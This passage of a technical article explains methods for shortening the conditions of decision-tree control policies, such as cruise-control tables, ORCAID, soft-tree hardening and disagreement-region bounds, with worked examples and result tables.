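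All the coefficients match those in the tree, and Jüngermann and colleagues describe the constant as the only difference from the polynomial derived by hand. Part of that difference is a slip in their short formula, which omits the factor ½ from the area of a triangle and so has 16 where 14 is correct. The rest is harmless. The constants in the tree fit a rule that the gap must stay above 5, which would put the limit at 19. Since the listed speeds are even and the gaps are whole numbers, the terms without the constant always add up to a whole number, and 19.5 gives the same answers as 19. (The papers print the constant as +19.5 in the text, but only the minus sign in the thesis agrees with the physics.)

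The first condition follows from the same reasoning for a car that holds its speed for a second instead of accelerating. In the other condition, the term de multiplies a gap by a speed, which has no obvious meaning here. But the program only reaches this condition when e is at most −5, and the only such speed in the table is −6. So −0.333de is 2d, and the test amounts to 2d + f ≤ 9. Because e is fixed in this branch, d and de are interchangeable, and the program happened to keep the less readable one.

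The 11-node tree was also hard for people to derive by hand, and an earlier version had 25 nodes. Jüngermann and colleagues also tried to generate the conditions automatically by substituting the equations of motion into one another. Reaching the hand-made condition takes seven rounds of substitution, and they estimated that the second round alone would produce about 10¹⁸ candidates.

### Results on other controllers

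Jüngermann and colleagues tested the method on 28 controllers and kept all permitted actions in each. In 25 cases the best tree with quadratic conditions was no larger than the best one with oblique conditions, and in 8 it was less than half the size. Ten trees had the smallest possible number of nodes, compared with two before. A controller with k distinct sets of permitted actions needs a tree of at least 2k − 1 nodes, because each set needs its own leaf. The table shows some of the cases, and a dash means the program did not finish within three hours.

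| Controller | States | Axis-aligned | Oblique | Quadratic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 320,523 | 869 | 369 | 11 | 9 |
| Ten-room heating | 26,244 | 17,297 | 147 | 49 | 49 |
| Pole on a cart | 271 | 253 | 183 | 169 | 169 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 6,339 | 3,769 | 3,787 | 475 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 915,877 | 916,685 | 602,335 | 31 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 338,283 | – | – | 1,839 |

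The cruise tree has two more nodes than the minimum because two of its leaves permit the same actions, "brake or hold speed". One leaf applies when the car is already at top speed, and the other when accelerating would be dangerous. Merging them would save two nodes but make the tree harder to understand.

The heating tree, by contrast, has the minimum size but long conditions. Its ten temperatures allow 65 linear and quadratic terms, and some conditions still contain up to 35 after the program has tried to remove each one. For the helicopter and the truck, even a perfect tree would have hundreds of nodes or more. Jüngermann and colleagues report the number of nodes for all 28 controllers but the number of terms for only a few, so the results give more evidence about tree size than about the length of conditions. They also developed the method on the cruise controller. Favouring axis-aligned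 tests helped greatly there but improved only two of the other cases.

### Choosing one action among several safe ones

When even the smallest exact tree is too large, a designer can give up some of the permitted actions. If the only goal is to avoid unsafe states, any choice works as long as each state keeps at least one safe action, but the choice greatly affects the size of the tree. For an earlier version of the cruise table, Ashok and colleagues needed 987 nodes to represent all permitted actions. Choosing one safe action per state at random increased this to 382,737 nodes, more than the number of states in the table, because the actions chosen for neighbouring states no longer matched.

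Engineers sometimes prefer a particular action, such as the one that uses the least energy or the one already in use. The original dtControl instead favours the most frequent permitted action, as it did for the heating tree, and counts again at every node. Ashok and colleagues found that the best choice of actions depends on how the states are split, but the program fixes the choice before it compares splits. Suppose one state permits a, b and c, a second permits a, b and d, and a third permits x and y. One leaf with a and b would serve the first two states, but ordinary entropy treats all three as equally different. In dtControl 2.0, the score accounts for shared actions, and the program stops splitting as soon as all the states at a node have an action in common. This reduced the helicopter tree from 221 nodes to 123.

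For the cruise controller, choosing one action per state gives a tree with three nodes and a single test, which makes the car brake until it reaches its minimum speed. Braking is safe in almost every state, so it is the obvious choice for a program that minimises the number of distinctions. Under this policy the car can never hit the one in front, because it ends up reversing at 6 and the front car cannot reverse any faster, but the policy is useless as cruise control. A person who reads the tree sees this problem immediately, but an exact check against the table cannot reveal it, because the table records only which actions are safe and not whether the car gets anywhere.

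Designers can avoid this by choosing the strongest safe acceleration in each state before they build the tree. They can also keep all the safe actions and let a human driver choose among them, with the tree acting as an emergency brake.

If the policy has to reach a goal, choosing freely among the permitted actions can break the guarantee. Ashok and colleagues give the example of a state that permits both waiting and moving on. Each action may be acceptable as part of a longer plan, but a tree that always waits never reaches the goal. They suggest computing the table so that every permitted action makes progress. They also propose looking for simpler policies that make larger changes but stay within ε of the best value, an idea behind the later tool dtControl2+ε.

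### States that are not in the table

An exact tree reproduces any mistakes in the model. In the earlier cruise model, the sensor had a range of 200 and cars could reverse at up to 10. When a front car drove out of range, a new one could appear at any speed, so a car driving away at 20 could be replaced within a few seconds by one reversing at 10. The safe policy therefore slowed down as the gap approached 200, although it could drive at full speed with a gap of 150. Jüngermann and colleagues fixed this by extending the sensor's range and limiting the reversing speed.

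The guarantee also covers only the states in the table. The cruise table contains only even speeds, partly because dtControl's developers changed the original model, in which newly arriving cars could have odd speeds. Suppose the finished tree controls a real car that is reversing at 5, while the front car is reversing towards it at 6 and the gap is 9.1. The first condition does not require braking. In the next branch, −0.333de + f − 9 is about 0.15, so the tree permits the car to accelerate. After one second the gap is 7.1 and the car is reversing at 3. It then brakes as hard as it can, but by the time it is reversing at 6 the gap has shrunk to 4.85, below the limit of 5 that the constants imply. The tree is therefore wrong here, although it is correct in all 320,523 listed states. Rounding the speed to −6 before consulting the tree wouldn't help, because the tree permits acceleration there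 too.

Other tables do cover the values in between. Tools such as SCOTS divide a continuous state space into small cells and compute actions that are safe for a whole cell. As Ashok and colleagues point out, such a controller needs a refinement step to run on the continuous system, which finds the cell that the measured state belongs to. Skipping this step and putting the raw measurements straight into the conditions of a simplified tree can change the result of a test. An axis-aligned test is unaffected if its threshold lies on the border between two cells. But an oblique or quadratic boundary usually cuts through cells, so a raw measurement can fall on the other side of it from the point that the program checked.

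## How can terms be removed when the policy is known only from samples?

A neural network that controls a robot takes continuous inputs, so nobody can list every state, but a program can feed the network any state and record the action. A condition that agrees with every recorded action may still be wrong in states that nobody tried. Researchers get short trees either by fitting a tree to the network's actions and removing parts that hardly affect its output, or by training a tree on rewards and simplifying it during or after training.

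ORCAID, the method by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, uses the first approach. It is designed for continuous actions, such as a motor force anywhere between −1 and 1, so each leaf holds a linear formula for every motor. Both the split conditions and these formulas can have too many terms.

### Which states to sample

A running policy visits some states far more often than others. A pendulum that has swung up stays upright for the rest of the episode, so a tree fitted to raw recordings would mostly learn what to do when the pendulum is upright. To avoid this, ORCAID sorts the recorded states into clusters, picks clusters at random with equal probability, and adds noise to the centre of each. The network then gives the action for the resulting state. Every continuous variable is rescaled from 0 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 on five of the nine test tasks and as little as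 0.01 on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Half Cheetah has 17 state variables, so a grid with ten values per variable would have 10¹⁷ points, whereas ORCAID uses 40,000 samples.

ORCAID then collects more data with the rules in control, as in the imitation procedure described earlier, but keeps only states where the rules' action differs strongly from the network's. For a force between −1 and 1, the two actions must differ by more than 1.

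The number of clusters and the later rounds of data collection can greatly affect how well the rules perform. On Pendulum, rules from 15 clusters earned 92 per cent of the network's return, while rules from 5 clusters earned 68 per cent. Leaving out the later rounds of data collection made no difference on Pendulum, but on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, it lowered the rules' return from 90 to 72 per cent of the network's.

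### Fitting the tree and removing terms

ORCAID scores a possible split by fitting a linear formula to the samples on each side and computing the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the formula's action and the network's. The best split has the lowest error over both sides, weighted by the number of samples. There are too many possible oblique splits to try them all, so the program first compresses the variables into fewer dimensions. It then picks random groups of samples, draws a boundary through each group and keeps the best one. If the error is still too high, an evolutionary search adjusts the boundary's weights.

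Once a leaf has its formula, *backward elimination* shortens it. The program removes a term if the absolute value of its coefficient is below a limit ε, or if removing it raises the mean squared error by less than a limit δ. It repeats this until no term qualifies. The first test is fairly safe because the variables run from 0 to 1, so dropping such a term changes the action by less than ε. The second test also removes terms with large coefficients that add little to the leaf's accuracy, for example because the variable hardly varies there.

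However, δ limits only the average error across the samples. If a term changes the action by 1 in one sample out of a thousand and has no effect in the rest, removing it raises the error by only 0.001. A program with a full table can reject any removal that changes a row, but a program with only samples has to allow some error, because a linear formula rarely matches a network exactly even before any terms are removed.

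Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe backward elimination as part of the search for splits too, but their pseudocode applies it only to the leaf formulas. Some of the split conditions they print still leave out variables. A condition for Swimmer uses five of the eight variables, and one of three conditions for Pendulum uses two of the three variables.

The next step merges neighbouring leaves, which are leaves whose regions share a boundary. The program fits one formula to the samples of both leaves and accepts the merger if any of these holds:

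- the error over the joint region is below a limit τ
- the error in each of the two old regions is below τ
- the error in each old region grows by less than 5 per cent.

The limit τ is twice the error at which the program stops splitting, so merging can undo splits that seemed necessary earlier. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues intend this, so that the program can split finely first and then merge the parts that turn out to be similar.

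The first criterion can hide a bad fit in a small leaf. For the Mountain Car task, τ is 0.1. Suppose the joint formula has an error of 0.02 on a leaf with 950 samples and an error of 1 on a neighbouring leaf with 50 samples. An error of 1 is typical of a force that is off by half its full range. The joint error is 0.069, which is below τ, so the program may merge the leaves.

### Mountain Car in two rules

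In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out. The state is the position x and the velocity v, and the action is a force between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). ORCAID's example tree has four split conditions, c₀ to c₃, and five leaves. Merging gives four of the leaves the same formula. Their joint region is

(c₀ and c₁) or (c₀ and not c₁) or (not c₀ and c₂) or (not c₀ and not c₂ and c₃).

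The first two parts together cover every state in which c₀ is true, whatever c₁ says, so they reduce to c₀. By the same kind of reasoning, the whole expression reduces to "c₀ or c₂ or c₃". The program does this with the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard procedure for shortening logical formulas. What remains is:

```
if c₀ or c₂ or c₃:  force = 0.8x + 0.4
else:               force = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9
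```

The condition c₁ has disappeared with all its terms. This last step is exact, unlike merging and elimination, because the shorter expression is true in the same states as the longer one. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give the model a size of 16, counting five weights in the three conditions, six appearances of the conditions in the two rules, and five numbers in the formulas. They report that the model performs as well as the network.

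The rules are also easy to interpret. Since x and v run from 0 to 1, the first formula gives a force between 0.4 and 1.2 and the second a force between −1.4 and −0.3, though the task limits the force to between −1 and 1. The first rule therefore always pushes right and the second always pushes left, so the conditions determine the direction and the formulas affect only the strength. Marton and colleagues show a similar tree for the same task, trained on rewards rather than by imitating a network. It pushes the car in the direction the car is already moving, with a strength that depends mainly on the position.

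### Results on nine tasks

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues trained three networks for each task and three sets of rules for each network, and ran every set for 1,000 episodes. They compared ORCAID with axis-aligned trees and with Cubist, an older rule learner that combines single-variable conditions with linear formulas. Each cell below gives the model's size, its return as a percentage of the network's, and its mean squared error in thousandths. Errors can be compared only within a row, because the tasks have different action ranges.

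| Task | ORCAID | Axis-aligned tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 24 / 98% / 17 | 185 / 99% / 20 | 49 / 97% / 22 |
| Pendulum | 59 / 92% / 24 | 1,625 / 93% / 37 | 250 / 95% / 21 |
| Lunar Lander | 316 / 90% / 71 | 4,099 / 39% / 102 | 1,161 / 88% / 64 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 19 / 84% / 15 | 848 / 85% / 7 | 27 / 82% / 8 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 146 / 103% / 12 | 4,147 / 5% / 42 | 1,595 / 69% / 12 |
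| Reacher | 457 / 80% / 3 | 3,328 / 56% / 7 | 4,820 / 81% / 2 |
| Swimmer | 62 / 90% / 59 | 2,384 / 95% / 58 | 2,761 / 101% / 36 |
| Hopper | 720 / 89% / 51 | 4,238 / 17% / 56 | 850 / 86% / 46 |
| Half Cheetah | 3,215 / 78% / 51 | 6,032 / 47% / 72 | 7,500 / 85% / 42 |

ORCAID's models are the smallest of the three on every task. The counting method slightly favours ORCAID, because it counts all the task's variables at each leaf of an axis-aligned tree. A Hopper tree with a single test counts as 24, but would count as 9 under the definition used for ORCAID. Most gaps in the table are much larger than this difference.

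The method did worst on Half Cheetah and on Reacher, a robot arm task. The Half Cheetah rules lose about a fifth of the return and still contain more than 3,000 numbers, too many for anyone to read. On Swimmer, Cubist matched the network and ORCAID didn't, but Cubist needed a model more than forty times as large.

Elimination and merging probably did not limit ORCAID's performance. With merging switched off, the Swimmer rules grew from 62 to 78 and their score fell from 90 to 89 per cent. The Pendulum rules grew from 59 to 69 and also did slightly worse. No experiment switches off backward elimination alone, so it is unclear how much that step simplifies the rules.

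### Low error, poor return

On Hopper, the axis-aligned tree imitates the network almost as closely as ORCAID does, with an error of 56 against 51, but it gets only 17 per cent of the return, while ORCAID gets 89 per cent. On Inverted Pendulum, Cubist with one rule has an error of 17 and gets 101 per cent of the return. Adding a second rule reduces the error to 12, but the return drops to 63 per cent.

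Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute such cases to small deviations that compound over time and lead to different states. The squared error also ignores the direction of a mistake. A force that is always 0.1 too high has the same error as one that alternates between 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low, but the first keeps pushing a balanced pole to one side, while the second largely cancels out. An average also doesn't show whether the mistakes fall in states where precision matters. Both δ in backward elimination and τ in merging limit this error, so a simplification can stay within these limits and still ruin the policy. To guard against this, ORCAID measures the return after each round of retraining and stops if it has fallen.

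### Language models as judges of readability

Six language models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1, evaluated ORCAID's readability, and no people took part. The language models read pairs of models and rated them from 1 to 5 on fifteen questions. On Mountain Car, ORCAID's rules averaged 4.3, compared with 2.1 for the axis-aligned tree. ORCAID scored higher than the trees on seven tasks and lower on Hopper (2.6 against 2.8) and Half Cheetah (2.6 against 3.0).

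This is weak evidence. Several questions are about whether the number of regions or parameters is justified, so the ratings partly measure size again. The prompts also presented ORCAID as "Model A" and its competitor as "Model B", and a fixed order can influence a language model's verdict. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people followed single-variable trees more reliably than weighted sums, and most of ORCAID's conditions are weighted sums. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgements to future work.

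### Hardening a soft tree

The second route starts with a *soft tree*, whose smooth tests, like those of Silva and colleagues, send a state partly left and partly right at every node. *Hardening* turns it into an ordinary tree. In their version, each node keeps one variable, and their program divides the threshold by that variable's weight, reversing the inequality if the weight is negative. Each leaf keeps its most probable action.

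A small example shows how this changes decisions. Suppose a soft tree for balancing a pole has a single node. It weighs the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, both rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and gives the "true" leaf the share

μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4θ + 3ω − 0.4))).

The "true" leaf pushes right with probability 0.9 and the "false" leaf with probability 0.4, so the tree pushes right with probability 0.4 + 0.5μ. Hardening the test but keeping both variables gives "push right if 4θ + 3ω > 0.4". Keeping only the angle gives "push right if θ > 0.1". The table shows the preferred action in three states.

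| θ | ω | Soft tree | Hard test, both variables | Hard test, angle only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.6 | right (0.62) | left | right |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | left (0.46) | left | right |
| 0 | 0.5 | right (0.78) | right | left |

In the first state, hardening the test changes the action before any term is removed. In the soft tree, pushing right is the more likely action when μ is above 0.2, that is, when 4θ + 3ω is above about −0.99. Hardening raises the threshold on 4θ + 3ω to 0.4, because the hard tree no longer mixes the two leaves. In the other two states, the action changes because ω is dropped. In the second, the pole leans slightly right but is already swinging back quickly, and the shortened rule pushes right as if the pole were still falling.

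Silva and colleagues' CartPole tree lost almost nothing when hardened, but their rule lists lost more. A rule list is a tree in which one branch of every node leads directly to a leaf. Hardening reduced the average return of their CartPole list from 500 to 414, and of their list for a StarCraft II mini-game from 11.3 to 0.7. The hardened trees and lists still did better than trees the researchers had fitted to recorded actions, which averaged 66 on CartPole.

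Marton and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with their own soft trees. The return dropped from 500 to 128 on CartPole and from −310 to −1,343 on Pendulum, but barely changed on DistShift, a small grid world (0.954 to 0.932). The same method had caused almost no loss on CartPole in the other laboratory's comparison, so the loss depends on the particular tree that training produces as well as on the task.

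### Making the tree simple during training

The two sources of loss have different remedies. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (Moayyedi and Yang, 2026) deals with the soft tests by dividing the weighted sum z by a temperature T, so that the share becomes 1/(1 + exp(−z/T)). Lowering T brings the curve closer to a hard step. On a classification task with four classes, a soft tree trained at T = 1 classified 90.4 per cent of cases correctly, and its hardened version, which kept all the weights, 83.1 per cent. With training at T = 0.01 from the start, hardening lost little accuracy, but the tree was poor (77.6 per cent) because so steep a curve has almost no useful gradient. Lowering T gradually from 1 to 0.01 solved both problems, with an accuracy of 91.85 per cent before hardening and 91.80 per cent after it.

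To remove superfluous terms, Moayyedi and Yang add λΣ|w| to the training loss, where the sum runs over all the weights in the split conditions. Under this penalty, weights that contribute little shrink towards zero while the others adjust, so deleting the small weights afterwards has little effect. The program then cleans up the tree in three steps. It first replaces any node that has lost all its weights with the branch that the threshold alone selects. The other two steps, which are exact, cut branches that no state can reach because the conditions above them contradict one another, and remove tests whose two leaves hold the same action.

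They applied this to the upkeep of steel bridges. The state consists of the shares s₁ to s₄ of a bridge's girders in four condition classes, from best to worst, and each year the policy chooses between doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement. The soft tree had 9,216 parameters. After pruning, one condition was left:

5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0

If this condition is true, the policy repairs the bridge; otherwise it only maintains it. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the policy's average cost was 1,594 units, compared with 1,577 for the soft tree and 1,541 for a neural network. The weight λ must be chosen carefully, because making it ten times larger raised the soft tree's cost to 3,754. The pruned policy was not optimal, since adding a rule by hand, "rehabilitate if more than 10 per cent of the girders are in the worst class", lowered the cost slightly.

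Even this short condition is easy to misread. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough if s₁ is larger than s₂, but with 60 per cent of the girders in the best class and 30 per cent in the second, the left side is −0.65 and the policy orders a repair. The second term hardly matters. Because the shares add up to 1, the policy switches at a value of s₁ between 67.8 and 71.2 per cent, whatever s₂ is. The one-term rule "Repair if less than about 70 per cent of the girders are in the best class" is therefore nearly the same policy.

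SYMPOL, the method by Marton and colleagues, avoids hardening. Whenever the tree chooses an action during training, each node uses only its highest-weighted variable and rounds the output of its smooth function to 0 or 1. The program computes the gradient as if the selection and rounding had not happened, which is called the straight-through estimator. The tree that earns the rewards in training is therefore the same tree that people will read. SYMPOL averaged 500 on CartPole and −323 on Pendulum, close to the scores of the soft trees before hardening. On the lunar lander it reached only −57, while a neural network reached 241, so avoiding hardening does not make up for the limits of small single-variable trees.

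The trick uses the gradient of a slightly different function from the one that chooses the actions, and in reinforcement learning such errors can build up over many updates. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) presents DTSemNet, a method meant to remove this error by rewriting a hard oblique tree as an equivalent neural network. Each node computes z, its weighted sum minus the threshold, and the state goes right if z is positive. Each leaf's score is the total of |z| over all nodes, minus the |z| of every node on its path that would send the state away from that leaf. For example, if the root has z = 3 and its right child has z = −2, the state goes right and then left. The leaf it reaches scores 5, the leaf to the left of the root scores 2, and the remaining leaf scores 3. The leaf that the tree would reach always has the highest score,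 and gradient descent can train the scores using their actual gradient.

On tasks with up to 10 actions and 32 inputs, Panda and colleagues report that these trees match neural networks and clearly outperform other trees. Direct training avoids the loss from hardening, but each node still has a weight for every variable, so a penalty such as λΣ|w| is still needed to shorten the conditions.

### What a sampled check can show

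If a simplified tree chooses the same action as the original policy in each of 1,000 new states drawn at random, then with 95 per cent confidence the two disagree in fewer than 0.3 per cent of states drawn in the same way. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, an episode of 500 steps would still contain one or two disagreements on average. The states have to be new because the program used the old ones to choose which terms to remove. Sampling around evenly weighted clusters, as in ORCAID, gives rare situations more weight than they have in practice. This helps to find mistakes but does not measure how often they will happen in operation. To estimate that frequency, the states should come from runs in which the simplified tree is in control.

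Measuring the return has similar limits, since even a test of 1,000 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand failure. More samples reduce such gaps but cannot eliminate them. When the original policy is itself a tree, a calculation sometimes can. In the bridge example, a calculation that used no samples showed that dropping the s₂ term and keeping the threshold can change the action only if s₁ is between 67.8 and 71.2 per cent.

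## When does dropping a term leave the policy's behaviour unchanged?

In the bridge example, a short calculation found all the states in which a dropped term could change the action. The same calculation works for any oblique condition whose variables have known limits. But a tree can choose different actions in some states and still do its job, so designers first have to decide what should stay the same. They can ask for any of the following:

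- the same action in every state
- the same action in every reachable state, meaning every state the system can actually enter when the policy controls it
- the same specification met, where a specification is a requirement on every run, such as "the cars never collide"
- a similar average return.

If the simplified tree chooses the same action as the original in every state the original can reach, the two policies behave identically. Both start in the same states and take the same actions there, so they move to the same next states, where they agree again. The simplified tree therefore never reaches a state that the original cannot. A single disagreement breaks this argument, because it can take the simplified tree into states outside the comparison.

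Matching a policy in states it never visits is useful if something unexpected might happen, such as a person bumping into a robot, but it can also do harm. Engelhardt and colleagues mapped the actions of a neural network for Mountain Car and found a patch of "no acceleration" and a block of "accelerate right" that the network never entered in its own episodes. Shallow trees trained on random samples from the whole area picked up some of these pointless actions and performed badly. A tree with one condition, trained only on states that the network or earlier trees had visited, averaged −104.1, compared with −101.2 for the network. Each step lowers the score by one point, so the tree took about three more steps per episode on average.

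A policy that meets its specification doesn't necessarily earn a good return, and vice versa. The cruise-control tree that always brakes never causes a collision, but the car makes no progress. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes the opposite case. A neural network was turned into a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, where a paddle has to keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. Both earned the maximum return of 250 in tests, but from some starting positions near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not have this particular fault.

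### The disagreement region

The disagreement region is the set of states in which the original and the simplified tree choose different actions. For a single condition, it is easy to find limits for this region. Write the condition as

wx + g ≤ c,

where wx is the term to drop and g is the rest of the sum. Suppose x always lies within r of a midpoint m. Replacing x by m gives the shorter condition wm + g ≤ c. The two sums differ by w(x − m), which is at most |w|r in size. If the shorter sum is further than that from the threshold, both conditions give the same answer. They can differ only in the band

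c − |w|r < wm + g ≤ c + |w|r.

The two conditions may still agree on most states in the band, since they disagree only if x differs from m by enough, and in the right direction, to move the sum across the threshold.

Deleting a term without adjusting the threshold replaces x by zero, which can change the sum by much more than |w|r if zero is far from the midpoint m. Rounding follows the same formula as dropping. If a designer rounds w to w′ and lowers the threshold by (w − w′)m, the sum changes by at most |w − w′|r relative to the threshold. If a designer makes several changes to one condition, these bounds add up.

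In the heater rule 10T − B ≤ 150, the charge B lies within 45 of its midpoint, 55. Replacing B with 55 gives the shorter rule 10T ≤ 205. The two rules can differ only inside the band, which covers every temperature except 16 degrees, or 90 of the 100 states. They actually differ in 25. Deleting B without adjusting the threshold changes the action in 55 states.

### A shorter rule for Mountain Car

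Engelhardt and colleagues print another one-condition tree that solves Mountain Car:

0.3072x − 34.55v ≤ −0.1461

The car accelerates to the right if the split condition is true and to the left if it is false. The tree averaged −107.47 over 100 episodes, which counts as solving the task because it is above −110. The position x runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and the velocity v from −0.07 to 0.07. Over these ranges, the position term varies by 0.55 and the velocity term by 4.84, so the position term is the obvious one to drop.

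Solved for the velocity, the rule is "accelerate right if v ≥ 0.0089x + 0.0042". With m = −0.3 and r = 0.9, the position affects the action only when v is between −0.0064 and 0.0096, about 11 per cent of the velocity range.

The table compares three ways to remove the position term. The third column gives the share of the rectangle of positions and velocities in which the action changes. The last column gives the share of start states in which it changes. In a start state, the car is at rest at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4.

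| Position replaced by | Accelerate right if | Changed, whole rectangle | Changed, start states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (term deleted) | v ≥ 0.0042 | 3.2% | 62% |
| −0.3 (middle of the range) | v ≥ 0.0016 | 2.9% | 62% |
| −0.5 (middle of the start positions) | v ≥ −0.0002 | 3.0% | 38% |

The three rules are about equally close to the original over the whole rectangle, but they differ greatly at the start of an episode, when the car is always at rest. From rest, the original accelerates right if the car is to the left of −0.476, and left otherwise. Without the position term, the rule always accelerates left from rest, which differs from the original's action in 62 per cent of starts. Comparing the rules over the whole rectangle hides this because it gives a car at top speed as much weight as a car at rest.

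The rule with x fixed at −0.5 is also the easiest to explain. Its threshold differs from zero by only 0.3 per cent of the top speed, so the rule is nearly "push the way you are moving", which is what the Mountain Car tree of Marton and colleagues does. Deleting the term instead makes the car push left until it is rolling right at 6 per cent of its top speed.

These percentages don't measure how the return changes. The car has to rock back and forth anyway, so a first push in the other direction may matter little. Engelhardt and colleagues did not test any of the shorter rules, so one would have to run them to measure their return.

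### Comparing whole trees

In a larger tree, a changed test affects the action only if the state reaches that node and the two branches lead to different actions from there. An algorithm can find all such cases by pairing each leaf of the original tree with each leaf of the simplified tree that has a different action. The tests along the two paths and the limits on the variables are all linear inequalities, so a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, can determine whether any state satisfies them all. If no pair of leaves has such a state, the two trees agree everywhere within the limits.

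If a pair does have such a state, the linear program returns it as an example. For the Mountain Car rule without its position term, it might return x = −1.2 and v = −0.001, where the original accelerates right and the shorter rule accelerates left. A state takes the "false" branch only if the sum is strictly above the threshold, but linear programs allow equality. The program therefore maximises the amount by which the state exceeds these thresholds, and the disagreement is real only if that amount is above zero.

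The computation is practical for trees of moderate size. In a related computation, Bastani and colleagues use one linear program per leaf to find how far a given state can move before the tree chooses another action. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state for a 769-node tree that plays Atari Pong. At the same speed, comparing two trees of that size, with 385 leaves each, would take roughly 20 minutes.

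To restrict the comparison to reachable states, one can add known facts about them as linear inequalities, such as that the four shares of a bridge's girders add up to 1. Some facts cannot be written this way. Engelhardt and colleagues, for example, describe a pendulum's angle θ by cos θ and sin θ, whose squares must add up to 1. A linear program without this constraint may report a disagreement where both are zero, which is impossible for a real pendulum. Omitting a fact can cause such false alarms, but it cannot make the program miss a real disagreement.

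### Why balancing tasks are delicate

How often a policy enters the disagreement region depends on where it spends its time. Engelhardt and colleagues measured this with distance plots, which show for each step of an episode how far the state is from the boundary of a split condition. For a condition Σwᵢxᵢ ≤ c, the distance is

d = |Σwᵢxᵢ − c| / √(Σwᵢ²).

Changing the units multiplies all distances to the same boundary by the same factor, so the plot keeps its shape. The ranking of raw coefficients can change with the units.

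In an episode of the lunar lander, the state comes close to all three of the tree's boundaries within about 40 steps and stays close to them until the lander touches the ground at about step 280. In a balancing task, a band that covers 3 per cent of all possible states can contain most of the states that occur.

In the pendulum episode that Engelhardt and colleagues plot, the state reaches the boundary of the tree's root condition at about step 64, slightly before the pendulum is upright, and then follows the boundary to the goal. For small angles θ, this boundary is approximately the line ω = −5.3θ, where ω is the angular velocity. The policy increases ω when the state is below the line and decreases it when the state is above the line.

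The physics explains why such a line works. A pendulum comes to rest exactly at the top if its kinetic energy equals the potential energy it still has to gain:

mℓ²ω²/6 = mgℓ(1 − cos θ)/2

With g = 10 and ℓ = 1, this gives a speed of about 7.7 sin(θ/2), or 3.9θ for small angles. Engelhardt and colleagues print 5.5 instead of 7.7 because they omit a factor of 2 under the square root. The tree's line corresponds to a somewhat faster approach than free coasting, but the idea is the same.

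A single wrong push close to the boundary usually does little harm, since the policy was about to change direction anyway. Changing the boundary's tilt is more dangerous. For example, dropping ω from the pendulum's root condition would make the boundary θ = 0. The policy would then push the pendulum towards the top until it got there, without braking first, and it would overshoot.

Mountain Car and Acrobot (in which a two-part arm has to swing up to a given height) have no balance point, and the state crosses a boundary as the system swings rather than settling near it. When the position term is dropped from the Mountain Car rule, the simplified and original rules disagree in short bursts around the points where the car turns back.

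### When feedback corrects a wrong action

A policy that observes the results of its own mistakes can often correct them. If a simplified heating rule leaves the heater off one step too long, the room gets slightly colder, which makes the rule more likely to switch the heater on.

Whether a simplified tree's run stays close to the original's can depend on whether gaps between the two runs shrink or grow over time. In a simple model, each disagreement between the trees widens the gap by at most δ. If the gap otherwise shrinks to 90 per cent of its size at every step, it never exceeds 10δ, however long the episode lasts. If it instead grows by 10 per cent per step, it can exceed 1,100δ after 50 steps.

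Even the original policy cannot recover from some mistakes. Once a car is closer to the one in front than its braking distance, no later action helps. The original policy could recover from other mistakes, but the simplified tree cannot because it lacks the necessary term. For example, a CartPole rule that ignores both the cart's position and its velocity does not respond when the cart drifts towards the end of the track. Small errors in the same direction can then add up and end the episode, even though none of them would have mattered alone.

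### What disagreements cost in return

An exact formula, which researchers now call the performance difference lemma, connects the disagreement region to the return. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for discounted rewards. The version for episodes of fixed length T, which Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, sets as an exercise, is

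R(original) − R(simplified) = Σₜ E[Vₜ(sₜ) − Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here sₜ is the state that the simplified tree reaches at step t, and aₜ is the action it takes there. Vₜ(s) is the expected return from following the original tree from s until the end of the episode. Qₜ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the original tree.

To see why this holds, suppose the simplified tree controls the first few steps and the original tree controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later reduces the expected return by exactly one term of the sum, so moving it from the start of the episode to the end reduces the expected return by the whole sum.

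The term is zero wherever the two trees agree, so the loss depends only on how often the simplified tree enters the disagreement region and how much each wrong action there reduces the return. Suppose episodes last 500 steps. If the simplified tree disagrees in a tenth of all steps and loses 0.02 points each time, the average return falls by 1 point. A tree that fails completely in one episode out of a thousand, as in the earlier example, loses only 0.5 points on average, so it has the higher average return.

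The states in the formula come from runs of the simplified tree, so recordings of the original are not enough to calculate the loss. The formula's terms can also be negative, since a simplified tree earns more reward if it avoids some of the original's mistakes.

Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example of how poorly the number of disagreements between two policies can predict the difference in their rewards. A player starts in the middle of a long row of squares. The best policy is to walk left and, at the second-to-last square, step down to a large prize. Another prize, worth up to one point less, is at the right end of the row. Suppose the row extends 99 squares in each direction and the large prize is worth 300 points. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy in only one square, but it misses the step down and gets nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees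 with the best policy in every square except the last one on the right, and it gets more than 299 points.

This is a reason to weight states by how much a wrong action would reduce the return, as in the imitation variant described earlier. Bastani and colleagues, who introduced that variant, needed 769 nodes for a perfect score at Atari Pong with the weighting and 7,967 without it.

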